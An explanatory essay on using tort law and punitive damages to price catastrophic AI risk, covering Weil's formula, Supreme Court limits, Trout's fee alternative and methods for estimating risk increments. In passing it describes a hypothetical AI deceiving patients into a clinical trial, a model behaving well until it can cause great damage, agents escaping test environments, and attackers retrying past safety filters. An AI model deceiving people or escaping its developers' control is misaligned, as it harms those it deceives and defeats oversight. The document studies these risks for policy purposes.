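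The mistake also weakens the incentive to take precautions. Suppose the developer has installed the filter (precaution A) but not the access checks (precaution B), and ordinary harm has fallen in proportion to catastrophic risk, to $12 million. Due care would have prevented half of that harm and $30 million of expected catastrophic harm. With a consistent baseline, the developer expects to pay $30 million in punitive damages and $6 million in compensation if it is held liable. The access checks cost $20 million, so it buys them if it thinks its chance of being held liable is above 56%. If the court divides by the full $12 million of ordinary harm, the punitive damages fall to $15 million, and the developer buys the checks only if it thinks that chance is above 95%.

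In the last row of the table, a court that copied Weil's formula into a negligence case without changing any of the numbers would still collect the correct $70 million. This is because the 30% of ordinary harm that goes uncompensated happens to equal the 30% of catastrophic risk that due care would have left. The unchanged formula would collect too much ($90 million) if due care would have prevented 90% of the ordinary harm, and too little ($50 million) if it would have prevented only half.

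An elasticity can correct for this. Let *E* be the percentage of catastrophic risk that the omitted precautions would have removed, divided by the percentage of ordinary harm they would have prevented. A plaintiff who proves negligence should then receive

*S = CP × (N/CT) × E*

where *N* and *CT* are the totals for the whole deployment. If due care would have prevented 90% of the ordinary harm and 70% of the catastrophic risk, *E* is 0.78. Each dollar of successful claims brings about $3.89 in punitive damages, and $18 million of claims brings $70 million. The only change from Weil's formula is that *E* stands alone instead of being divided by an average. Without that division, the elasticity determines how much the developer pays as well as who receives it.

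The right divisor also depends on the evidence of causation. If nobody can tell which injuries due care would have prevented, the probability that it would have prevented any given plaintiff's injury is 70%, so every plaintiff recovers in full under the more-likely-than-not rule. Successful claims then total $20 million, and dividing $70 million by $20 million is correct after all. The safe rule is to divide by the harm for which plaintiffs will actually recover, whichever baseline the court uses for *N*.

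### A precaution that would have prevented only the near miss

Weil's imagined AI system deceives patients into joining a clinical trial. Suppose the developer carelessly left out a step in which a nurse confirms each patient's consent in person. The nurse would have discovered the deception, so the patients can recover damages for their injuries. But the step would have left the model just as prone to deceive people, so it would not have changed the model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

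With due care as the baseline, the punitive award for catastrophic risk is zero, because the developer's negligence caused the injuries but added nothing to the $100 million of expected catastrophic harm. With a no-deployment baseline, *N* is still $100 million, so there is a punitive award.

The near miss is evidence that a catastrophic risk exists, but it doesn't show that a nurse would have made a catastrophe less likely. It is still alarming, because a model that deceives patients to fill a clinical trial might deceive people about more dangerous things. The deception may also show that the developer should have known its model was dangerous, which could help a plaintiff prove some other omission.

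The plaintiffs' best response would be to plead a different precaution. If a reasonable test before release would have revealed the deception and led the developer to retrain the model, the failure to run that test could account for both the injuries and part of the catastrophic risk. If retraining would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by 4 in 100,000, the wrongful increment would be $40 million. The plaintiffs would have to show that the test was worth its cost and would probably have worked, which is harder than showing that a nurse could have asked a question.

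Weil's formula also gives these patients little if precautions against their injuries wouldn't reduce the catastrophic risk. The relevant precautions are those companies would tend to take if they expected to pay heavily for such injuries. Such a company might well hire the nurse as the cheapest solution, and the patients' elasticity would then be zero. Any other injured people with a positive elasticity would share the whole $100 million. If there were none, the average elasticity would also be zero, and the formula would give no answer because it would divide zero by zero.

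### Current American limits on punitive damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil told AXRP that recklessness is roughly gross negligence, where the balance of costs and benefits is lopsided. Neither ordinary negligence nor strict liability for a careful defendant is enough. He wants courts or legislatures to drop the requirement, because damages can be too low to deter dangerous conduct even when no one was reckless.

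For now, the requirement rules out charging a careful developer for its residual risk, since a developer that took due care wasn't reckless. It may also reduce the charge for a careless one. A jury could find it reckless to omit the filter, which would have prevented four times its cost in expected harm, but merely negligent to omit the access checks. If punitive damages covered only the reckless omission, *N* would be $40 million.

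States have broad discretion over punitive damages, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process also forbids "grossly excessive" awards (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The Supreme Court considers how reprehensible the conduct was, whether the award is reasonably related to the actual and potential harm to the plaintiff, and what penalties the law provides in comparable cases.

The case most helpful to Weil is the US Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, had agreed to pay Alliance royalties on a promising piece of land. It then bought a worthless deed for $6,000 and used it to cast doubt on Alliance's title, hoping to renegotiate the royalties. The scheme failed. A jury awarded Alliance $19,000, its cost of defending against TXO's lawsuit, and $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times as much. The Court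 let the award stand, and the lead opinion relied partly on the millions of dollars at stake.

That opinion also discusses someone whose dangerous conduct happens to injure nobody and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. According to a passage reproduced in Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, a jury could award thousands of dollars in punitive damages to discourage such conduct. An AI near miss looks similar, because the actual injury is much smaller than the potential harm.

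*TXO* supports counting harm that didn't happen, but not using a no-deployment baseline. The potential harm was what Alliance would have lost if the fraud had worked, compared with a world in which TXO honoured the agreement, not one in which TXO had never gone into the oil business. The equivalent for an AI developer is the risk added by its misconduct, which is $70 million in the example.

A developer could also distinguish *TXO* on its facts, because TXO was trying to take the royalties, whereas an AI developer isn't trying to cause a catastrophe. The Court had earlier approved a test that considers the harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct. A harm with a probability of 10 in 100,000 is not likely in the ordinary sense, even if it is large enough to matter.

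Ten years later, the US Supreme Court was stricter in *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell*. An insurer's mistreatment of its customers had led to $1 million in damages for emotional distress and $145 million in punitive damages. According to the official summary that FindLaw reproduces, the Court applied a presumption against a 145-to-1 ratio. The Court also said in its opinion that single-digit ratios were more likely to be constitutional.

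All four awards to the software company would pass that guideline, since the largest is five times its loss. But the ratio depends on how much harm the near miss caused. If the model had caused only $2 million of ordinary harm, the four baselines would give ratios of 50, 35, 20 and 10. A judge who capped punitive damages at nine times compensatory damages would reduce all four awards to $18 million. In Weil's clinical trial example, each patient would receive 200 times her loss. The formula gives the largest multiples when a near miss does little harm but reveals a great danger, so a ratio limit cuts those awards most.

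In *State Farm*, the Court also held that a state can't punish conduct that was lawful where it occurred, and that evidence of such conduct must be connected to the plaintiff's specific injury. The Court was discussing the insurer's business in other states, so the passage doesn't settle how to treat residual risk. Still, if negligence law permits a careful release, punishing a developer for the $30 million of risk that such a release would carry looks like punishing lawful conduct. The required connection to the plaintiff's injury also fits a claim based on the omission that caused it.

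The biggest obstacle is the US Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). The widow of Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker, sued the maker of his cigarettes for deceiving him about the danger. Her lawyer asked the jurors to consider how many other people like him there had been in Oregon over the past 40 years. They awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held 5–4 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the case.

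The Court gave two practical reasons. A defendant can't raise defences against absent victims, for example by showing that a particular smoker knew the risk. And a jury would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt. The Court added that the potential harm its earlier cases allowed juries to consider was harm to the plaintiff.

Almost all of *N* is potential harm to other people. If 300 million people shared the catastrophic risk equally, one plaintiff's share of the $100 million would be about 33 cents. With due care as the baseline, her share would be about 23 cents. A plaintiff might argue that *TXO* counted the full amount at stake without reducing it for the chance that the scheme would fail. The potential harm to her might then be her own death, which American regulators value at around $10 million. That would allow a much larger award, but its size would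 not depend on *N*.

Weil could try to distinguish *Philip Morris* by arguing that a catastrophe that never happened has no victims who might bring their own lawsuits or against whom the developer might need a defence. This answers the Court's first reason fairly well, but it strengthens the second, since a jury would have to guess the size of a hypothetical disaster as well as the number of victims. It also doesn't overcome the Court's statement that potential harm means harm to the plaintiff.

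A jury may still consider danger to the public when deciding how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was. The Court refers to showing that "the conduct that harmed the plaintiff" also put the public at substantial risk, which again suggests a baseline. In a negligence case, that conduct is the omission of a precaution, not the deployment as a whole. If the only proven omission is the missing nurse in the clinical trial, that omission posed no catastrophic risk to the public.

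The cases therefore favour considering the wrongful increment rather than the whole risk, but a jury still can't just add that increment to its award. The increment can justify a larger punishment by making the conduct look worse, within whatever ratio the courts accept.

Legislation would help with some of this. Weil told AXRP that a state could abolish the recklessness requirement by statute, either for AI or in general, and that a clear statute might also satisfy the Court's concern that defendants get fair notice of a penalty. But fair notice was only one of the Court's concerns in *Philip Morris*, and a state statute can't override the Court's rule about absent victims.

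Weil added that a legislature might have to change how the law values death, since almost no state compensates for the loss of life itself. If *N* is taken literally as the damages that courts would award after a catastrophe, it would be zero for a quick and painless human extinction, because nobody would have medical bills and no relatives would be left to sue. Weil doesn't expect a court that accepted the rest of his argument to set *N* at zero in that case, but he thinks current law could lead courts to undervalue deaths in smaller catastrophes.

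Courts and legislatures have so far dealt mainly with other AI harms. Ramakrishnan describes new state and federal legislation and the first major group of lawsuits about general-purpose models, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The statutes mostly address harms that models have allegedly already caused, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots. Weil is still developing the proposal, and Ramakrishnan cites a version of his paper due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

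### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's scheme. The scheme would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way, which might violate due process and would affect all of tort law. Near misses that correlate with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of the correlation would be improvised and erratic. Developers would learn so little from the resulting awards about what to fix that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

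Weil had discussed most of these problems on AXRP before Trout's paper appeared, and he largely agrees about the law. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts hadn't adopted the idea. Weil said he didn't expect courts to follow his advice either, though he thought plaintiffs should ask them to. He also agreed that it would be odd to change the rules on punitive damages for AI alone. But he thought a general change might have little effect elsewhere, because regulation often displaces tort law for other catastrophic risks.

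Weil answered the objection that near misses are scarce by arguing that the scheme doesn't need many. It influences developers if they expect that a near miss will probably come before a catastrophe and will be expensive. That is right if the expectation is realistic, a limit that Weil (2024) again concedes in *The limits of liability*. The worst case would be a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because its developer could pay nothing for either ordinary harm or the catastrophe.

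Weil argues that erratic juries don't have to be accurate in each case, because if their errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the developer still expects to pay the right amount. This is true only if juries' average estimate is right for each level of care. Suppose juries always guessed that *N* was $70 million, whether or not a developer had installed the filter. That might be about right on average across the industry, but the filter would save a developer nothing in punitive damages. Errors also don't cancel if ratio limits or bankruptcy cut off the largest awards.

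The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a simpler formula, in which punitive damages rise with the number of items that apply from a checklist of ways an AI system might kill everyone. That would leave juries less discretion. Weil objected that the items aren't always yes-or-no questions and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. A checklist is also a weak way to compare a developer's conduct with a baseline, because it describes how dangerous the system is, and most of the answers would be the same whether or not the developer had been careful.

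Trout would replace the punitive awards with a fee that developers pay the government before each large training run, in return for cover against disasters. To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a survey how likely they are. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, an expert who expects the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

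The fee has two clear advantages over a punitive award. It doesn't depend on a near miss, and it isn't a punishment, so the cases on punitive damages don't directly apply. It would work as a price even for a disaster that left no government to pay the claims. But it uses the same baseline as Weil's *N*. Trout's sample question is how likely a given disaster is within a certain time if someone trains a model with a certain amount of computing power. The natural comparison is with not training the model, so even a careful developer would pay for its residual risk.

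Weil told AXRP that he generally likes taxes on harmful activities but doubts that one would work for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, while two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers alike. Trout makes a similar criticism of American nuclear power, where the government based each plant's fee on its maximum output, so the fee gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. Yet Trout also recommends basing the AI fee on computing power. If the fee depended on nothing else, a developer would pay $100 million with or without precautions A and B, and would have no financial reason to take them. For the fee to reward precautions, the survey would also have to ask about each developer's safeguards.

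Weil's other argument against a tax is that nobody can assess a model's risk well enough before deployment, whereas a near miss reveals something about it. His own formula limits this advantage because *N* is judged as of training or deployment. A court may use the near miss to find out what the developer should have known, but not to raise the estimate because an accident later occurred. If a reasonable estimate was impossible at the time, it is unclear what number the jury should use.

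The fee and the award could also affect what developers are willing to find out. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Punitive damages for recklessness make this worse, because a developer's own test results may be the best evidence that it knew about a danger and ignored it. Trout's survey would pay developers for informative answers and let them report how risky they thought a model was without revealing the secret details behind the estimate.

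Weil and Trout would both put some of the money into safety research. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests sending part of each punitive award to an AI safety fund. Trout would use the fees to match what developers contribute to research projects, with a larger top-up for projects with more contributors. Neither payment depends on a particular plaintiff's losses, so a fund could receive money for risk to the whole public. But calling part of a punitive award a contribution to a fund wouldn't necessarily satisfy *Philip Morris*, which limits what a jury may punish, whoever receives the money.

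## Can the increments be estimated?

The increments in the example are exact only because its probabilities are invented. A real court would have to estimate two risks, the developer's and the baseline's, for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Some baselines make this much easier than others. An experimenter can give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, but has no easy way to find out how well a competitor guards its model.

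### A trial with a control group

Experiments are well suited to a pre-AI baseline because a control group without AI can stand in for the comparison world. In the largest public trial of this kind in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received training only in safety and how to use language models.

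Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the 95% interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, the value for no effect.

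This trial was too small for a developer to use as proof that its model added nothing. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but there were so few successes that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Even with a precise ratio, a court could not calculate the increment without knowing the baseline risk. The pooled model's estimate of the ratio for the core sequence as a whole was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Suppose that novices without AI had a 5 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that AI changes only how often they succeed. The best estimate of the increment is then 1.6 in 100,000, or $16 million in expected losses, but the interval runs from a reduction of $15.5 million to an increase of $67.5 million.

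The figure of 5 in 100,000 has to come from somewhere else, and experts disagree about such figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculated the yearly chance of a genetically engineered pandemic implied by two groups' forecasts. The baseline rate was 0.04% for superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, and 0.18% for specialists in the subject. If AI multiplied both rates by the same amount, the specialists' increment would be four and a half times the superforecasters'.

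The trial also used models from mid-2025, several generations older than the ones developers were releasing in late 2026. These models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and a model that makes fewer such mistakes might help more. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that part of the difficulty was manual skill that better text answers might not teach. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because users will become more skilled and developers will connect models to laboratory tools. The results appeared only in February 2026, so they would not show what the developer of a mid-2025 model should have known at launch.

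### Building a risk model from steps

A trial measures one factor in the risk, which also depends on how many people try, how often they try, and how much damage they do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, 2025) sets out a way to estimate all of these factors. The method was developed mainly for cyberattacks.

An analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The taxonomies in the paper allow 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps a small set that is plausible and representative. The analyst then breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack. If *n* is the number of attackers, *k* their yearly attempts, *p₁* to *pₘ* the chances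 of success at the steps, and *D* the damage, then

*expected yearly harm = n × k × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ × D*

Each step's probability assumes that the attacker has succeeded at the previous ones.

The analyst first estimates these numbers for a world without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To check the expert review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

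To estimate the numbers for the case with AI, the analyst picks benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and asks experts to suppose that a model can solve every problem up to a certain difficulty. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that model could write the necessary malware. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them. When a new model appears, the analyst can use its benchmark score to get an estimate without interviewing the experts again. This is an advantage over trials, which are expensive and soon out of date. Finally, a computer draws thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

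Suppose an analyst arrives at these figures for one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 110 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of spreading through it | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of locking the files | 10% | 15% |
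| Damage per successful attack | $5M | $6M |
| Expected harm per year | $20M | $89M |

The increment is about $69 million a year. Because the factors are multiplied together, expected harm more than quadruples even though no factor rises by more than half. Errors multiply too, so if the experts had set each of the six figures in the last column 20% too high, the total would be about three times what it should be.

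Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. The best models of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers collected estimates from nine human experts and from language models playing the part of experts. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities, but the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, which would rule out using them to set a damages award.

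Hong and colleagues' trial and its companion survey give another reason for caution about expert judgement. Specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of participants would finish the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, and AI made no visible difference to completion.

The method is also weakest on the attacks that matter most for estimating a catastrophic increment. Its ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so they probably understate total risk if a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those attacks separately. Their scenarios also lean towards attacks that have happened before.

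In loss-of-control scenarios, the risk without AI is zero, because no AI system could escape from its developer in a world without AI systems. The whole risk therefore counts as added, but the analyst has no historical record on which to base an estimate. For criminal attacks on companies, an analyst can look up how often attackers succeeded before they had AI and estimate how much a model helps. The effect of AI on loss-of-control risk can't be expressed as a multiple in this way, since any multiple of zero is zero. The break-ins during testing in 2026 offer some evidence about the early steps, such as how often agents leave a test environment, but very little about how often such an escape would end in a catastrophe.

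### The same model with and without a precaution

For a due-care baseline, the matching experiment would give two groups the same model, with the filter on for one and off for the other.

Neither the biology trial nor the cyber study makes this comparison. Hong and colleagues gave everyone in the AI group models without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified open model. Both studies are therefore evidence about what AI adds when no safeguard works. A third group in the biology trial, using models with classifiers, would have helped show what the classifiers prevent.

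That group would have had to be large. Suppose 6% of people finish a dangerous task with an unfiltered model and 3% with a filtered one. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, roughly ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Comparing how many dangerous requests the model answers with and without the filter is much easier than measuring how many catastrophes the filter prevents. But the share of requests a filter blocks is not the share of catastrophes it prevents, because attackers try again. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and an attacker needs to get through only once. An attacker who tries 10 times would then have about a 65% chance of getting through.

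| Attempts before the attacker gives up or loses access | Chance of getting through | Reduction in risk from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |

A plaintiff's expert who tested single requests would conclude that the filter prevents 90% of attacks. If attackers could make 20 attempts each, the correct figure would be 12%. The filter's value therefore depends on whether the developer also closes the accounts of people who keep trying. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) judged virtually all safeguards of the time unreliable and advised companies to ignore safeguards when setting some of their risk limits.

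A court deciding how much weight to give such a test could borrow four criteria from *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which discusses which tests European regulators may reasonably demand. A test should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes, specific to the risk in question, and rigorous in its measurement. A test that lets the expert try each request only once is unrealistic if real attackers keep trying. A test isn't sensitive if it is so hard that the model fails with or without the filter.

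An easy test can still be useful to a defendant. HonestCyberEval, one of the evaluations that Mougan and colleagues discuss, points a model to the code that contains a security flaw. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to find and exploit such flaws in the real world. Success proves much less, because real attackers have to find the flawed code themselves.

Precaution A, the filter, is the easiest of the three to test in this way. For B, the access checks, a tester could try to open accounts with false documents and count how many the developer approves. That would measure how many impostors the checks stop, but not how many of those impostors are dangerous. Nobody can run a with-and-without test of C, the delay, because its benefit depends on what the extra months of testing would have uncovered.

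### What outsiders can't see about rivals

Using industry practice as the baseline requires estimating how much risk a typical rival creates. An outsider can send requests to a rival's public product and record the answers. But when the product refuses, the outsider often can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or a filter blocked the answer. The outsider also can't see how many users the rival has banned, how often its staff miss a warning, how well it protects the model from theft, or what its employees do with unreleased models. If a rival publishes its model's weights, the model is easier to examine, but the rival can't stop other people from removing its safeguards.

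Company safety frameworks fill few of these gaps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the points at which companies consider a model's hacking ability too dangerous. It found that the companies generally gave no probabilities, relied on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and often did not make clear whether they were assessing the model alone or the model as people would use it. Six companies that had promised to publish a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so by the time of the study. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published one nor promised to.

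A court can order the defendant to hand over its records. It may be able to get some from rivals in the same country, though they will want to protect their trade secrets. It will have less success with companies abroad.

These gaps are more serious because the increment over industry practice is a small difference between two larger numbers, 10 and 8 in 100,000 in the example. If each estimate could be wrong by a quarter in either direction, the developer's risk would be between 7.5 and 12.5 in 100,000 and the rivals' between 6 and 10. The increment could then be anything from −$25 million to $65 million, and the court wouldn't know whether the developer was more dangerous than its rivals. A no-deployment baseline that counts rivals has the same problem and also requires an estimate of displacement.

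### From $7 million to $700 million

So far the example has used a developer's risk of exactly 10 in 100,000. Suppose the evidence shows only that it lies between 1 and 100 in 100,000. If precautions A and B would have removed 70% of the risk, the increment over due care is between $7 million and $700 million. This range spans a factor of 100, while the choice of baseline changed the original figures by at most a factor of five.

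The level of risk also affects what due care requires. If each precaution costs the same as before and removes the same share of the risk, precaution A is worth its cost only when the risk is above 2.5 in 100,000, B only above about 6.7 in 100,000, and C only above 50 in 100,000.

| Actual risk (per 100,000) | Increment if due care is always A and B | Precautions worth their cost | Increment over those precautions |
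|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7M | None | $0 |
| 10 | $70M | A and B | $70M |
| 100 | $700M | A, B and C | $800M |

At the lowest level, omitting the filter wasn't negligent, because it would have cost $10 million and prevented only $4 million of expected harm. At the highest level, the developer should also have delayed the release.

A court therefore needs less information to find negligence than to calculate damages. To find that the developer should have taken both A and B, it only needs to be satisfied that a reasonable estimate at the time of release was above 6.7 in 100,000. It doesn't have to choose between 10 and 40, although the award would be four times as large at 40.

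A single award based on expected harm should use the average of the plausible values. Suppose the risk lies between 1 and 100 and every equal step on a logarithmic scale is equally likely, so the risk is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The median is then 10, but the high values raise the average to about 21.5. Due care still consists of A and B, and the increment is about $150 million, roughly twice the amount calculated from the median.

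Raman and colleagues note that a developer could compare a safety limit with either the average estimate or the upper end of its range, and they recommend a margin of safety. A cautious regulator might prefer the upper end, which makes sense for deciding whether to allow a release. But a regulator who used it to set a price would charge this developer $700 million for a risk worth $150 million on average, and could stop releases that are worth their cost.

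### When a ratio is better known than a level

The 70% in this calculation may be much easier to establish than the 10 in 100,000. Suppose a precaution lowers an attacker's chance of success from *p* to *p′* but changes nothing else. With *n*, *k* and *D* as before, the precaution prevents a share of the risk equal to

*(nkpD − nkp′D) / nkpD = 1 − p′/p*

The number of attackers, their attempts and the damage all cancel. The human experts in the cyber study disagreed most about these quantities, although the researchers point out that probabilities may have varied less only because they can't exceed 100%. A court could therefore be fairly confident that a filter removes 40% of a risk while having very little idea how large the risk is.

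The cancellation fails if the precaution also changes who attacks or how often. Strict access checks may discourage some people from trying, which would lower *n* too. Attackers who fail may try more often, which raises *k*. The ratio is also hard to estimate when successes are very rare. In the biology trial, only a few per cent of participants in each group finished the core sequence, but the ratio between the groups could have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

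Knowing the ratio can be enough to show whether an omission more likely than not caused an injury, or to help divide a fixed award among plaintiffs, but setting a charge for catastrophic risk also requires knowing the level of risk. If the court in the example knew the level was 10 in 100,000 but was unsure whether due care removes 60% or 80% of the risk, the increment would be between $60 million and $80 million. Uncertainty about the level produces a much wider range.

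### Estimating after a near miss

Under Weil's proposal, a jury would make these estimates after a near miss but would have to value the risk as it reasonably appeared at training or deployment. Suppose that at launch the developer reasonably thought its model had a 90% chance of being a mild type, with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance of being a dangerous type, with a risk of 91 in 100,000. The weighted average risk is 10 in 100,000, as in the main example. Suppose also that a near miss follows 50% of releases of the dangerous type and 5% of releases of the mild type.

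If a near miss occurs, the chance that the model is the dangerous type rises from 10% to about 53%, and the estimated risk rises to about 48 in 100,000. Anyone deciding whether to keep the model running should use these revised figures. But a jury that used the new risk estimate to price the original decision would charge $480 million for a risk worth $100 million when the decision was made.

Errors in the other direction would not balance this error, because if no near miss occurs, the estimated risk falls to about 6 in 100,000 but nobody sues. People also tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. This hindsight bias could push a jury's estimate even above the 48 in 100,000 that the new evidence supports.

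A near miss can also distort the ratio. At launch, a reasonable estimate was that the filter would remove 40% of the risk. If the filter would certainly have blocked the attacker's request in the near miss, jurors may see it as nearly complete protection. If they credited it with preventing 90% of a 48 in 100,000 risk, they would set the increment for omitting it at more than $430 million instead of $40 million. If the attack would have slipped past the filter, they could wrongly conclude that a worthwhile precaution was useless.

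A written risk model could help keep the estimates for the two dates separate. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which link many probabilities so that new evidence about one updates the others. A regulator monitoring a deployed AI model would want every update, but a court could run the same network with only the evidence available at launch, excluding the near miss.

A developer's estimate from before the release would be free of hindsight, but a developer that expected a court to rely on the estimate would have a reason to make it low. Experts who recorded their predictions elsewhere would be easier to trust. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before trials of AI assistance and compare them with the results. If enough experts did this, a court could at least find out whose past estimates had been too high or too low.
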